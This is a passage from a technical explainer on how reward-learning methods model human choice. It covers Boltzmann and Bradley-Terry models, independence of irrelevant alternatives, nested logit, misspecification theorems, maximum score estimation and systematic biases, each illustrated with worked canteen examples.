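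One remedy that Xu and colleagues mention is to convert each choice from a long list into several pairwise choices. Counting the chosen reply as beating each of the others doesn't help in their three-reply example, since the minority's reply still beats each majority reply in four out of seven comparisons. Asking annotators to rank all three replies would work, because 60% of them would put both majority replies above the minority's.

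Some training methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* is meant to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, but it uses the probability of each message as that message's reward. In a simplified calculation where the majority's idea has 10 possible wordings and the minority's has 100, a chatbot trained this way expresses the majority's idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since these can be worded in more ways.

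Ordinary pairwise training has a subtler weakness when annotators disagree. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by their average win rate against everything else in the dataset, so an answer's rank depends on which other answers are included. In an invented example, three descriptions of Paris focus on romance, art and food. Romance beats art in 60% of comparisons and food in 55%, while art beats food in 70%. Romance therefore has the highest average, at 57.5% against 55% for art. Adding two copies of the food description lowers romance to 56% and raises art to 62.5%, so art now ranks first even though nobody's opinion has changed.

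In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method isn't robust to near-copies, or *approximate clones*. They propose weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Two near-copies then split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. They also prove that, with this weighting, adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the learned reward if annotators value similar answers similarly and the dataset has enough comparisons of every pair.

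In a test with simulated annotators and descriptions of Paris, adding clones changed the topic that the standard method rewarded most from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues say that the test doesn't show how common clones are in practice. Their guarantee also requires many comparisons of each pair, whereas a newly generated chatbot answer may appear in only one comparison.

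Another approach replaces the single reward with a voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates training with two options and then adds a third. Standard training then switches from the majority's favourite to the other original option. A *maximal lottery*, which picks probabilities that no alternative would beat on average in a majority vote, still favours the majority's favourite. IIA here concerns how a group's decision changes with the menu, not the odds in one person's choices. A single simulated example can't establish that maximal lotteries are stable in general.

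### What nesting repairs

IIA lets an engineer add or remove actions without recalibrating the odds between the others, which Pitis considers valuable for systems that change over time. He also suggests testing the assumption by checking whether the log-odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed. Where the options really are distinct, assuming IIA may do little harm.

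*Nested logit*, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, keeps IIA among similar options and relaxes it elsewhere. The modeller sorts the options into groups, or nests. Within nest $k$, choice follows a Boltzmann model with its own parameter $\beta_k$. The probability of choosing the nest itself is

$$P(\text{nest } k) \propto \exp(\mu V_k), \qquad V_k = \frac{1}{\beta_k} \ln \sum_{a \in k} \exp(\beta_k Q(a))$$

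where μ sets how strongly choice favours better nests. If μ equals every $\beta_k$, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. A smaller μ makes options in the same nest compete mainly with one another. With the ten paraphrases in one nest and the distinct reply in another, the paraphrases get 91% if μ equals $\beta_k$, 76% if it is half as large and 56% if it is a tenth as large.

Nested logit also connects the two models that gave different predictions for the canteen queues. Counter A had one dish worth 1, and counter B had ten dishes worth 0.5 each. If each counter is a nest and μ is 1, setting $\beta_k$ to 1 gives the whole-course model's prediction, a 14% chance of choosing A. As $\beta_k$ grows, this chance rises towards the action-value model's 62%, reaching 48% at $\beta_k = 4$. The two models therefore differ partly in how much weight they give to ten similar dishes.

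Nested logit adds a parameter and requires deciding how to group the options into nests. Pitis describes training on feedback with nested logit as, to his knowledge, an open direction. Nesting also doesn't account for some violations of IIA, such as attraction and compromise effects, in which a new option changes people's preferences between the old ones.

### How minimal is a model with IIA?

The Boltzmann model adds two assumptions to what Shah asked for, IIA and the requirement that odds depend only on differences in value. IIA rules nothing out when there are only two options, so the only remaining assumption is the shape of the curve. With longer lists, IIA is a substantive claim about how people choose, and both Debreu's example and the route experiment suggest that it is wrong when options resemble one another.

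An observer who drops IIA can't simply fall back on Shah's two requirements, because a model that handles duplicates properly can break the ranking condition that better options are chosen more often. If ten paraphrases of one reply are each slightly better than a distinct reply, a person may still choose the distinct reply more often than any one of the paraphrases. The ranking condition is plausible only when the options differ in ways the person cares about.

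Compiling that list requires some knowledge of the person's preferences. Gul and colleagues stress that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser and not on the physical objects, since a red bus and a blue bus are different options for someone who cares about colour. An observer who merges them can't learn that preference, but one who lists them separately will underestimate how much people who don't care about colour like buses. Freedman and colleagues suggest a longer list to avoid missing options, which makes this underestimate more likely unless the model also discounts similar options.

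## When a wrong human model still recovers the right preferences

No human model describes real people exactly, so a useful guarantee has to hold even when the model is wrong. Some errors are harmless. If the diner's β is 3 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers differences in reward that are three times too large, but still learns that the diner likes soup best, then curry, then salad.

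Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to separate the harmless errors from the others. They compare two human models: the learner's model $f$, and a model $g$ of how the person really chooses. If the true reward is $r$, a learner with unlimited data settles on a reward $\hat r$ for which its own model reproduces the behaviour it sees:

$$f(\hat r) = g(r)$$

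The learner's model is robust to the error if $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r$ for every reward the person might have.

In the canteen, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 solves this equation by taking the logarithm of each dish's share. Suppose soup is worth 2, curry 1 and salad 0, and the diner takes soup at 60% of lunches, curry at 10% and salad at 30%. With salad fixed at 0, the learner infers 0.69 for soup and −1.10 for curry. It correctly ranks soup first but wrongly ranks salad above curry.

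### Two goals

Whether that result is good enough depends on what "equivalent" means. Skalse and Abate use two definitions, both about *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action in every situation.

The weaker goal is to recover the optimal policies, so that any policy that is best under the inferred reward is also best under the true one. In the canteen, this means identifying the favourite dish. The stronger goal is to recover the order of all policies, so that if one policy earns more than another under the inferred reward, it also does under the true one.

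The stronger goal requires more than a ranking of the dishes. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the same ranking as rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, but only the second set ranks getting curry for sure above an even chance of soup or salad. In a single decision like lunch, the order of all policies determines every reward once a zero point and unit are chosen.

### What the Boltzmann model can get wrong

Theorem 56 of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is the closest formal match to Shah's two requirements. It shows that a Boltzmann learner is certain to recover the optimal policies if and only if, in every situation, the person gives every action a positive probability and the best action the highest. These conditions are full support and the weak form of the ranking condition, and they apply to the person's real behaviour, not to the learner's model. The diner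 who takes soup 60% of the time meets both conditions, but the diner who takes the eye-level curry 67% of the time doesn't, and the learner gets his favourite wrong.

Both conditions are slightly stricter than they need to be in practice. If two actions tie for best, the theorem requires the person to take them equally often. A diner who likes soup and curry equally, but takes curry more often because it is easier to reach, breaks this rule. The learner concludes that curry is his only favourite, but serving him curry is still optimal. The paper remarks that most sensible algorithms would treat an action the person never takes as merely rare, so the full-support condition could probably be dropped. If the diner never eats salad, the learner keeps lowering its estimate for salad and still ranks soup highest.

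The learner's own model needs full support, meaning that it gives every action a nonzero probability. The perfect-optimiser model, which gives suboptimal actions no probability, is not robust to any error under either definition.

Theorem 57 covers the stronger goal of recovering the order of all policies, and its conditions are much stricter. A Boltzmann learner is certain to recover this order only if the person is also a Boltzmann chooser, though the person's β may differ from the learner's. The person's β may also depend on their rewards, so people with strong tastes may choose more carefully than people with mild ones, but each person's β must be the same in every situation.

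Suppose the diner has a β of 2 at lunch and 0.5 when he chooses between the bus and his bicycle. Soup is worth 1 more to him than curry, and cycling is worth 1.5 more than the bus. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both choices infers differences of 2 and 0.75. It correctly concludes that cycling and eating soup is best. But if the soup has always run out by the time cyclists arrive, he has to choose between the bus with soup and the bicycle with curry. The bicycle with curry is better for him by 0.5, but the learner ranks the bus with soup higher by 1.25.

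The table lists what the theorems guarantee for a Boltzmann learner.

| How the person really chooses | Optimal policies recovered | Order of all policies recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, with a different β that never changes | yes | yes |
| Boltzmann, with a β that varies between situations | yes | no |
| Any other rule with full support that makes the best action likeliest | yes | no |
| Boltzmann choice among whole courses of action | no | no |
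| Boltzmann, with a different discount factor | no | no |
| Boltzmann, with different beliefs about what actions lead to | no | no |

The whole-course model fails because it can make the worse queue more likely than the better one. A learner that uses this model can still meet the stronger goal if the value of its own version of β is wrong, but, like a Boltzmann learner, it can tolerate no other error.

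The paper argues that a continuous model can't avoid depending on β unless it ignores rewards entirely. If a model predicts the same behaviour when all rewards shrink by the same factor, its predictions stay the same as the rewards approach zero. By continuity, they must also approach the predictions it makes when every reward is zero. The model must therefore make those same predictions for all rewards. The only models that can respond to rewards without depending on their scale are those whose probabilities change abruptly as rewards change, such as one with fixed probabilities of choosing the best, middle and worst dishes.

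### Wrong discounting and wrong beliefs

The last two rows of the table are the most surprising because they hold no matter how small the error is. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the present value of a reward for each step it lies in the future. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 one step away counts as 900 now.

Suppose the canteen offers a prepaid card. The diner's discount factor is 0.9, and he chooses as though taking the card were worth 1 less than doing without it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can explain this with a reward of −1 for the card. A reward of 909 today followed by −1,000 tomorrow explains it equally well, because 909 − 910 is also −1. At the diner's real discount factor, the second reward would make the card worth 909 − 900 = 9, so he ought to take it. The observer cannot tell from his choices at the canteen which explanation is right.

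Differing beliefs about the environment cause the same problem. Suppose waiting in the queue gives an even chance of soup or salad, and waiting is worth 1 on average. The rewards for these outcomes could be 2 for soup and 0 for salad, or −998 for soup and 1,000 for salad. If one party thinks the chance of soup is 51% instead of 50%, waiting is still worth about 1 under the first pair of rewards, but about −19 under the second.

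In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small error of this kind is not guaranteed to produce a reward with similar optimal policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove differences that don't affect the order of policies, then rescale both rewards to the same length and take half the distance between them. Rewards that order all policies identically are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1. On the canteen menu, swapping the rewards of soup and curry gives a distance of exactly 0.5. If the discount factor or the beliefs about the environment are wrong, even by an arbitrarily small amount, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

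These are worst cases, and they depend on huge rewards that almost cancel. A learner biased towards small numbers would choose −1 for the prepaid card and do no harm. The 2023 paper also notes that the problem with discounting disappears if we know the reward is attached to a single event. But then the protection comes from an assumption about rewards, which may be false. Loans and deposits, for example, involve large sums that nearly cancel.

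Even a correct human model can't guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will work in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) addresses this by letting the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then keeps asking for demonstrations wherever its uncertainty about the reward matters most. After $n$ rounds, the loss from acting on the inferred reward is roughly proportional to $1/n$ in every available environment. In the paper's tests, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

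Villin and colleagues' main results assume that the learner knows the expert's β. If it doesn't, the same guarantees hold with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. A wrong β is harmless under Theorem 57, but it matters here because Villin and colleagues score behaviour by reward plus an entropy bonus, which makes the scale of the reward matter. The added error can therefore arise even when the expert chooses better than the learner assumes. For example, a diner with β = 3 gets a higher average reward than one with β = 1, but his choices have much less entropy, so he is suboptimal by 0.25 by the standard of a learner that assumes β = 1.

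### Small errors in behaviour

A learner has to estimate probabilities from a finite record of behaviour, so ideally a small error in the observed behaviour would always lead to a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. They also prove that no continuous human model has this property.

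The canteen example shows why. If the dishes are worth 0.02, 0.01 and 0, a Boltzmann diner with β = 1 takes them at 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% of lunches. If they are worth 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the first and last percentages swap. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the percentage for each dish differs by less than one point between them.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that its proof shows a problem only among rewards very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. To avoid the problem, the learner has to assume that the *differences* between rewards are not tiny, because a diner with rewards of 100.02, 100.01 and 100 behaves just like the nearly indifferent one. It also has to assume that the differences are not enormous, because diners with rewards of 100, 50, 0 and 100, 0, 50 both eat soup at practically every lunch.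 For people who care moderately about what they are choosing, the result is much less alarming than it first appears.

### Why the right order can mislead

Theorem 56 covers choices in situations where the learner has watched the person. Most applications have to predict what the person would want in a new situation, and the two requirements are not enough for that, even in their full form.

Suppose an extra slice of bread is worth 1 to the diner and a dessert is worth 2. When two trays differ in value by 1, he picks the better one 60% of the time, and when they differ by 2, he picks it 99% of the time. He always favours the better tray, and he favours it more strongly when the gap is larger. The observer watches him choose many times between trays with and without the extra slice, and between trays with and without the dessert. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 then infers

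$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41 \text{ for the bread}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = 4.60 \text{ for the dessert}$$

Both numbers are positive and in the right order, but the learner now values a dessert at eleven slices of bread, whereas the diner values it at two. If the canteen offers him three slices in place of his dessert, the true change in value is 3 − 2 = +1, and he would accept 60% of the time. The learner calculates this change as 3 × 0.41 − 4.60 = −3.38 and predicts that he would accept 3% of the time.

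Observing the trade itself would help, but no pair of values fits all three kinds of choice, so the learner has to compromise. The best compromise depends on how often each kind appears. If all three are equally common, the best-fitting values are 1.02 for bread and 2.84 for dessert, and the trade comes out as a small gain of 0.22. If the trade is one-tenth as common as each of the others, the values are 0.79 and 3.19, and the trade comes out as a loss of 0.82. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't fit people's preferences perfectly, the reward it learns depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

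In 1983 the economist Paul Ruud gave conditions on the mix of comparisons under which a model with the wrong noise distribution still recovers the right weights, apart from their overall scale. For pairwise choices, the main condition is that when comparisons are grouped by the true gap in value between the two options, the average difference in each feature within a group is proportional to that group's gap. This holds, for example, if the differences in bread and dessert follow bell curves centred on zero.

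This works because the Boltzmann learner's penalty is a convex function of the predicted gap. For any candidate weights, replacing each predicted gap with its average among comparisons that have the same true gap therefore can't make the fit worse. Under Ruud's condition, these averages are a multiple of the true gaps, so some multiple of the true weights fits at least as well as any other weights, and the learner finds that a dessert is worth two slices. The comparisons in the canteen example fail the condition because each varied only one feature. An engineer can address this when designing the comparisons, but usually not when collecting whatever choices people happen to make.

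### Do better models give better rewards?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether improving a human model steadily improves the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average extra surprise from forecasting with the model instead of the true probabilities.

Hong and colleagues begin with a discouraging result. When actions are continuous, a learner can infer a very wrong reward even if its model differs from the person's actual behaviour by an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose diners serve themselves any amount of soup, and those who prefer tiny portions also have an odd attraction to exactly 0.83174 of a bowl, which the observer's model omits. The range is so narrow that the attraction hardly affects their overall behaviour. But if the observer sees only one portion,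 and it is 0.83174 of a bowl, it will infer a taste for large portions. Hong and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, since the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions.

Their second result is a guarantee. It requires the logarithm of every choice probability, as a function of the reward parameters θ, to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount $c$. If this *strong log-concavity* holds for both the person and the model, then

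$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average divergence over the situations the person encounters. The squared error in the reward therefore has a ceiling that falls in proportion to the error in the model.

The upper bound on the error in the inferred reward can be very high. A diner who always behaves as though his rewards for soup and curry were swapped satisfies log-concavity as well as an ordinary Boltzmann diner does, so the condition doesn't exclude systematic bias. If his rewards for soup, curry and salad are 2, 1 and 0, his divergence from the Boltzmann model is 0.42 and the squared error in the inferred reward is 2. With salad's reward fixed at 0, the guaranteed upper bound on that squared error is at least 21.

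Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from wrong beliefs about the environment or a wrong discount factor. With $|A|$ actions and no reward larger than $R_{\max}$, a discount factor of $\gamma'$ in place of γ gives

$$D \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}\,|\gamma - \gamma'|$$

For three actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the right-hand side is 5.5, which is a lot of surprise for an error of 0.01. The bound is still informative because it goes to zero as the two factors approach each other. Skalse and Abate proved that no guarantee of this sort was possible, but the two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues cap the size of rewards and assume that the data identify a single reward. Those assumptions exclude the prepaid card with its hidden 909 and −1,000.

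Skalse and Abate object to the assumptions, arguing that most real data are consistent with many rewards and that log-concavity is hard to interpret or check. They also object to comparing rewards by the ordinary distance between their parameters, which can be tiny when two rewards order all policies in opposite ways, as with the nearly indifferent diners.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. Hong and colleagues simulated several biases and also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of human models that ranged from a near-perfect player to the imitation itself. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its error fell steadily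 as the model became more human. But the test was favourable, because the learner had only one number to infer and each new model moved straight towards the truth. Engineers who fix one bias in a model and leave another in place can't be sure that the error will fall.

### Literal and pedagogic people

Sometimes the person knows that a machine is learning from them and tries to help. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a *literal* person, who simply pursues the reward, with a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions that reveal it. They ask which kind of person it is safer for a robot to assume.

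In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, it lowers that probability to zero, which rules out the truth if the person was literal and grass is allowed.

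Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. A literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. In the proof, the pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person. The literal pair in turn does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, because the literal robot is the best possible response to a literal person.

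They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. In one condition, participants were asked only to score points, and in the other they were told that a learner would watch. As predicted, assuming that people were teaching when they were only trying to score points was the worse mistake. But the robot that assumed people were only trying to score points also did slightly better when they were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching condition better than the literal model did. Simulations showed that this could explain only part of the gap, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

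The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the literal one and still led to worse inferences. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen, which translates easily to the canteen. Soup lovers take soup twice and curry once, and salad lovers take curry twice and salad four times. One model has exactly these frequencies. The other wrongly has salad lovers taking curry two thirds of the time. Starting from even odds, the accurate model treats curry as no evidence either way, while the inaccurate one takes it as a sign of a salad lover, which is right for two of the three curries. The inaccurate model therefore gives the true types a higher probability overall, 4/27 against 1/8. (The paper prints 8/81 for the first figure, which would contradict its own claim.)

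The example works only because the observer starts from even odds, although salad lovers make twice as many of the choices as soup lovers. With the correct starting odds, the accurate model recovers preferences better than the wrong one. So a perfect human model is still best, but when every available model is flawed, the one that best predicts behaviour isn't always the best guide to preferences.

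### Methods that use only the order

If the shape of the curve is the problem, a learner can try to do without it. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, introduced a method that does this. It looks for the weights $w$ that rank the chosen option above the rejected one in as many comparisons as possible:

$$\max_w \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\, w \cdot (x_i^{\text{chosen}} - x_i^{\text{rejected}}) > 0 \,\big]$$

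Here $x$ lists an option's features, such as slices of bread and desserts, and each comparison scores 1 or 0. For pairs, the method needs little more than the ranking condition, which is that the better option must win more than half the time. The margin above half doesn't matter and can vary from one comparison to the next.

From the diner's first two kinds of choice, maximum score can establish only that he likes both bread and dessert. It gives the 99% no more influence than the 60%, so it avoids the false conclusion that a dessert is worth eleven slices, but it needs trades to estimate what the dessert is worth. He usually accepts three slices for his dessert and usually refuses one, so the dessert is worth between one slice and three. Narrowing the range further requires many trades that are closer to even, because he is least consistent on those.

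The maximum score method learns slowly. Suppose the weights are wrong by a small amount $h$. The wrong and correct weights predict different choices only in comparisons within about $h$ of indifference, which are a fraction of about $h$ of the $n$ comparisons. In those, the better option wins only slightly more than half the time, by a margin that is also about $h$. The correct weights therefore gain about $nh^2$ points, while chance moves the score by about $\sqrt{nh}$. The signal exceeds the noise only when $h$ is larger than about $n^{-1/3}$. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the error does shrink at this rate. Halving the error takes eight times as much data with maximum score, and four times as much with a method that is given the curve relating value to choice probability. Reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data with maximum score and 100 times as much with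 the other method. A smoothed version that Joel Horowitz published in 1992 learns faster, but it assumes that choice probabilities change smoothly with value.

Chatbot developers may not even need to recover the weights. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model for picking the best of several answers only needs to rank them correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves the ranking, a property the paper calls *order consistency*. The Bradley-Terry model is one way to pursue this property. The paper's alternative is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins its comparison without seeing the rival answer, then use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

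The argument holds for choosing among finished answers. It doesn't extend to decisions under uncertainty, where rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 2, 1.5, 0 make different risks worth taking. The order also has to be right for new answers. In the bread and dessert example, a learner can order every observed pair correctly and still get the next one wrong.

Sun and colleagues prove a link between agreeing with annotators and agreeing with the true reward, but it requires extremely reliable annotators. If a reward model agrees with them on at least $1 - \delta\epsilon$ of comparisons, and they are accurate enough on all but a fraction κ of pairs, it orders at least $1 - 4\epsilon - \kappa - \delta$ of pairs correctly. With contractors as error-prone as Christiano and colleagues assumed, agreement can't exceed 95%. At that level, the best choice of δ and ε guarantees the correct order for only about 11%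 of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Learning the curve as well

Maximum score does not use the size of the choice probabilities. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) does, and it learns the link function from the data. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in their rewards, through the same increasing function for every comparison.

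Suppose the observer also sees the diner choose between a tray with two extra slices of bread and one with none, and he takes the extra bread 99% of the time. He takes the dessert at the same rate, so a dessert must be worth two slices to him, whatever the curve looks like. The observer can then correctly conclude that trading a dessert for three slices would gain the diner one slice.

In general, the learner could mistake a stretched version of the reward differences for the true ones. With at least three options, though, the stretching can only be multiplication by a constant, because the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, as in Pitis's argument for the exponential. This also requires comparisons varied enough to link the options.

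The unknown constant is the familiar problem of β, but Kallus doesn't need to solve it. The aim is to train a chatbot to earn as much reward as possible while staying within a fixed distance of its original behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which chatbot is best under that limit, so the learner doesn't need the scale.

Kallus offers three versions of the method. The first finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate chatbot and keeps the candidate with the best overall fit. It converges on the right answer, but at no guaranteed rate, and training can be erratic. The second estimates the curve separately, in a way that limits small errors in the curve to a second-order effect on the result. The third treats the task as a ranking problem. The second and third versions have guaranteed convergence rates. The experiments, on synthetic data and a small-scale test with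 the language model Qwen3, are proofs of concept.

Using the probabilities requires the curve to be the same for every choice. If the diner chooses carefully between desserts and carelessly between breads, a 99% rate for desserts no longer indicates the same strength of preference as a 99% rate for breads, and Kallus's learner will wrongly estimate how he trades one against the other. Maximum score would still get this right, given enough lunches, because he still picks the better tray more often than not.

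## Systematic bias: when people usually choose the worse action

Maximum score and Kallus's method don't assume the Boltzmann curve, but they still assume that people choose the better option more than half the time. Suppose a man chooses between cake and fruit after lunch every day. The fruit is better by 1 by his own judgment, because he cares about his health and regrets the cake by mid-afternoon. He still chooses the cake 70% of the time.

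### How a mistake becomes a preference

A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers the difference in reward from the odds:

$$\hat r(\text{cake}) - \hat r(\text{fruit}) = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.85$$

The true difference is −1. A different positive β would change the size of the inferred gap but not its direction. If the learner allows for a 10% chance of a random choice, as Christiano and colleagues did with their contractors, it treats some of the fruit choices as random, and the gap in cake's favour grows slightly, to 0.96.

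More data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. After 100 desserts, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. After 10,000, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which is far from the true gap.

The same thing happens with Bayesian updating. Suppose the learner considers two candidates, that cake is better by 0.85 and that fruit is better by 0.85, and starts with even odds. Each cake he chooses multiplies the odds on the first candidate by 7/3, and each fruit divides them by 7/3. Ten desserts at the usual frequencies give odds of 30 to 1 that he prefers cake, and 50 give odds of about 23 million to 1. Starting with odds of a thousand to one on fruit only delays this, since about 20 desserts bring the odds back to even.

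A learner could keep the true reward only by treating the record as extraordinary bad luck. If fruit is better by 1, the Boltzmann model gives cake a probability of 27% each day. Seven or more cakes in ten days would then happen about once in 180 tries, and 70 or more in 100 days less than once in a billion billion. In his interview with Filan, Shah compared this to a person who flips a coin each time he is in the situation and always gets tails, which Shah called a weird model of how the behaviour came about. Filan pointed out that a Boltzmann learner would instead infer a preference for the bad action, and Shah agreed.

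The problem comes from treating each dessert choice as independent, when the man has the same reason for eating cake from one day to the next.

### When a bias is harmless

Under many systematic biases, people still choose the best action most often. Suppose cake is worth 2 to the man immediately, and fruit is worth 3 to him later, through better health. He is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, except that he gives later rewards less weight than he would on reflection.

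| Weight he gives to later health | How often he takes fruit | Gap the learner infers in fruit's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 66.7% | 50% | 0 |
| 38.4% | 30% | −0.85 |

At a weight of 80%, the learner underestimates how much better fruit is but still serves him the right dessert, and the robustness theorem for optimal policies applies. At 66.7%, his choices contain no information about which dessert is better. Below that, he usually chooses the worse dessert, and the learner infers that it is better. Whether short-sightedness leads a Boltzmann learner to the wrong choice therefore depends on how short-sighted people are and on what they are choosing between.

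A mild bias reverses a choice only when the options are close in value. If the man gives later health a weight of 80%, he prefers the cake whenever the later benefit of fruit is below 2.5, but fruit is the better choice whenever that benefit is above 2. He therefore chooses wrongly only when the benefit is between 2 and 2.5, and he loses at most 0.5. At a weight of 38.4%, he can lose as much as 3.2.

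A learner given his weight could undo the distortion. It could set −0.85 equal to 38.4% of the later benefit, minus 2, and solve for the benefit, which is 3.

### Modelling the bias correctly

How much a learner gains from knowing the bias is the subject of a simulation study. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the *Bellman update*, the standard recipe for calculating how good a situation is for someone who plans perfectly:

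$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

The value of situation $s$ is the expected immediate reward from the best action, plus the discounted value of the situation $s'$ that comes next. Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing one part of this formula at a time.

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes takes a worse action |
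| The probabilities | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the outcomes are |
| The probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| The reward | Prospect bias | Feels each extra unit of gain or loss less, and may weigh losses more than gains |
| The sum | Extremal bias | Cares about the most rewarding moment instead of the total |
| The discounting | Myopia | Discounts the future too heavily, or ignores it beyond a fixed number of steps |
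| The discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Chan and colleagues first tested these people in 20 small random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The learner knew the bias exactly, watched up to 30 steps and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. They scored it by how much probability it gave the true reward.

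With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfect planner, which the researchers had expected to be the most informative. Strong optimism was the most informative. This comparison uses each bias at its best setting, and many other settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

A five-by-five grid illustrates the reason. Two cells hold rewards between 0 and 4, falling into a hole gives a reward of -10, and the ice diverts a fifth of all moves sideways. Suppose the larger reward is 4 and the smaller is either 1 or 0. A perfect planner detours around the hole to reach the 4 in both cases, so its route gives no information about the smaller reward. A myopic person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. A learner that models this five-step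 limit can therefore tell the two cases apart.

The same grid also shows what happens when a learner doesn't account for how far ahead a person plans. Someone who plans four steps ahead or fewer may see only the reward at the bottom of the grid and walk to it. A Boltzmann chooser would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice therefore infers that the two rewards are worth about the same, when the person chose the bottom one because they hadn't looked far enough ahead to see the top one.

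Chan and colleagues found the same benefit in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the learner had four candidate rewards to choose from. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same way under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise, which gave the learner about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

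In the last step, the learner no longer had the correct model and assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 whatever the person's real bias. This wrong assumption hurt the learner far more than the biases themselves had ever helped or hurt it. Sometimes it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting probabilities.

The cake example shows how this can happen. Before seeing any desserts, a learner with two equally likely candidates has a surprise of 0.69 at the truth. After 50 desserts, its surprise is 16.9, because it is now almost certain of the wrong candidate. This score penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a bad score does not necessarily mean bad decisions. The high β probably also made the result worse.

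The learner didn't need a perfect model to avoid most of this loss. In many cases it did much better than the Boltzmann learner if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better if it assumed that a myopic person discounted heavily when they really stopped planning after a few steps, or the reverse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the learner still needs a precise model to benefit from a bias rather than just limit the damage. They simulated all the people in their experiments, because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward.

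### Errors that persist

Another response is to leave the bias unspecified but assume that people repeat their past choices. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. Nearly anyone would predict route A on the fifth day, but a Boltzmann model that already knows the rewards still predicts route B, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

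Their model applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions or single journeys:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

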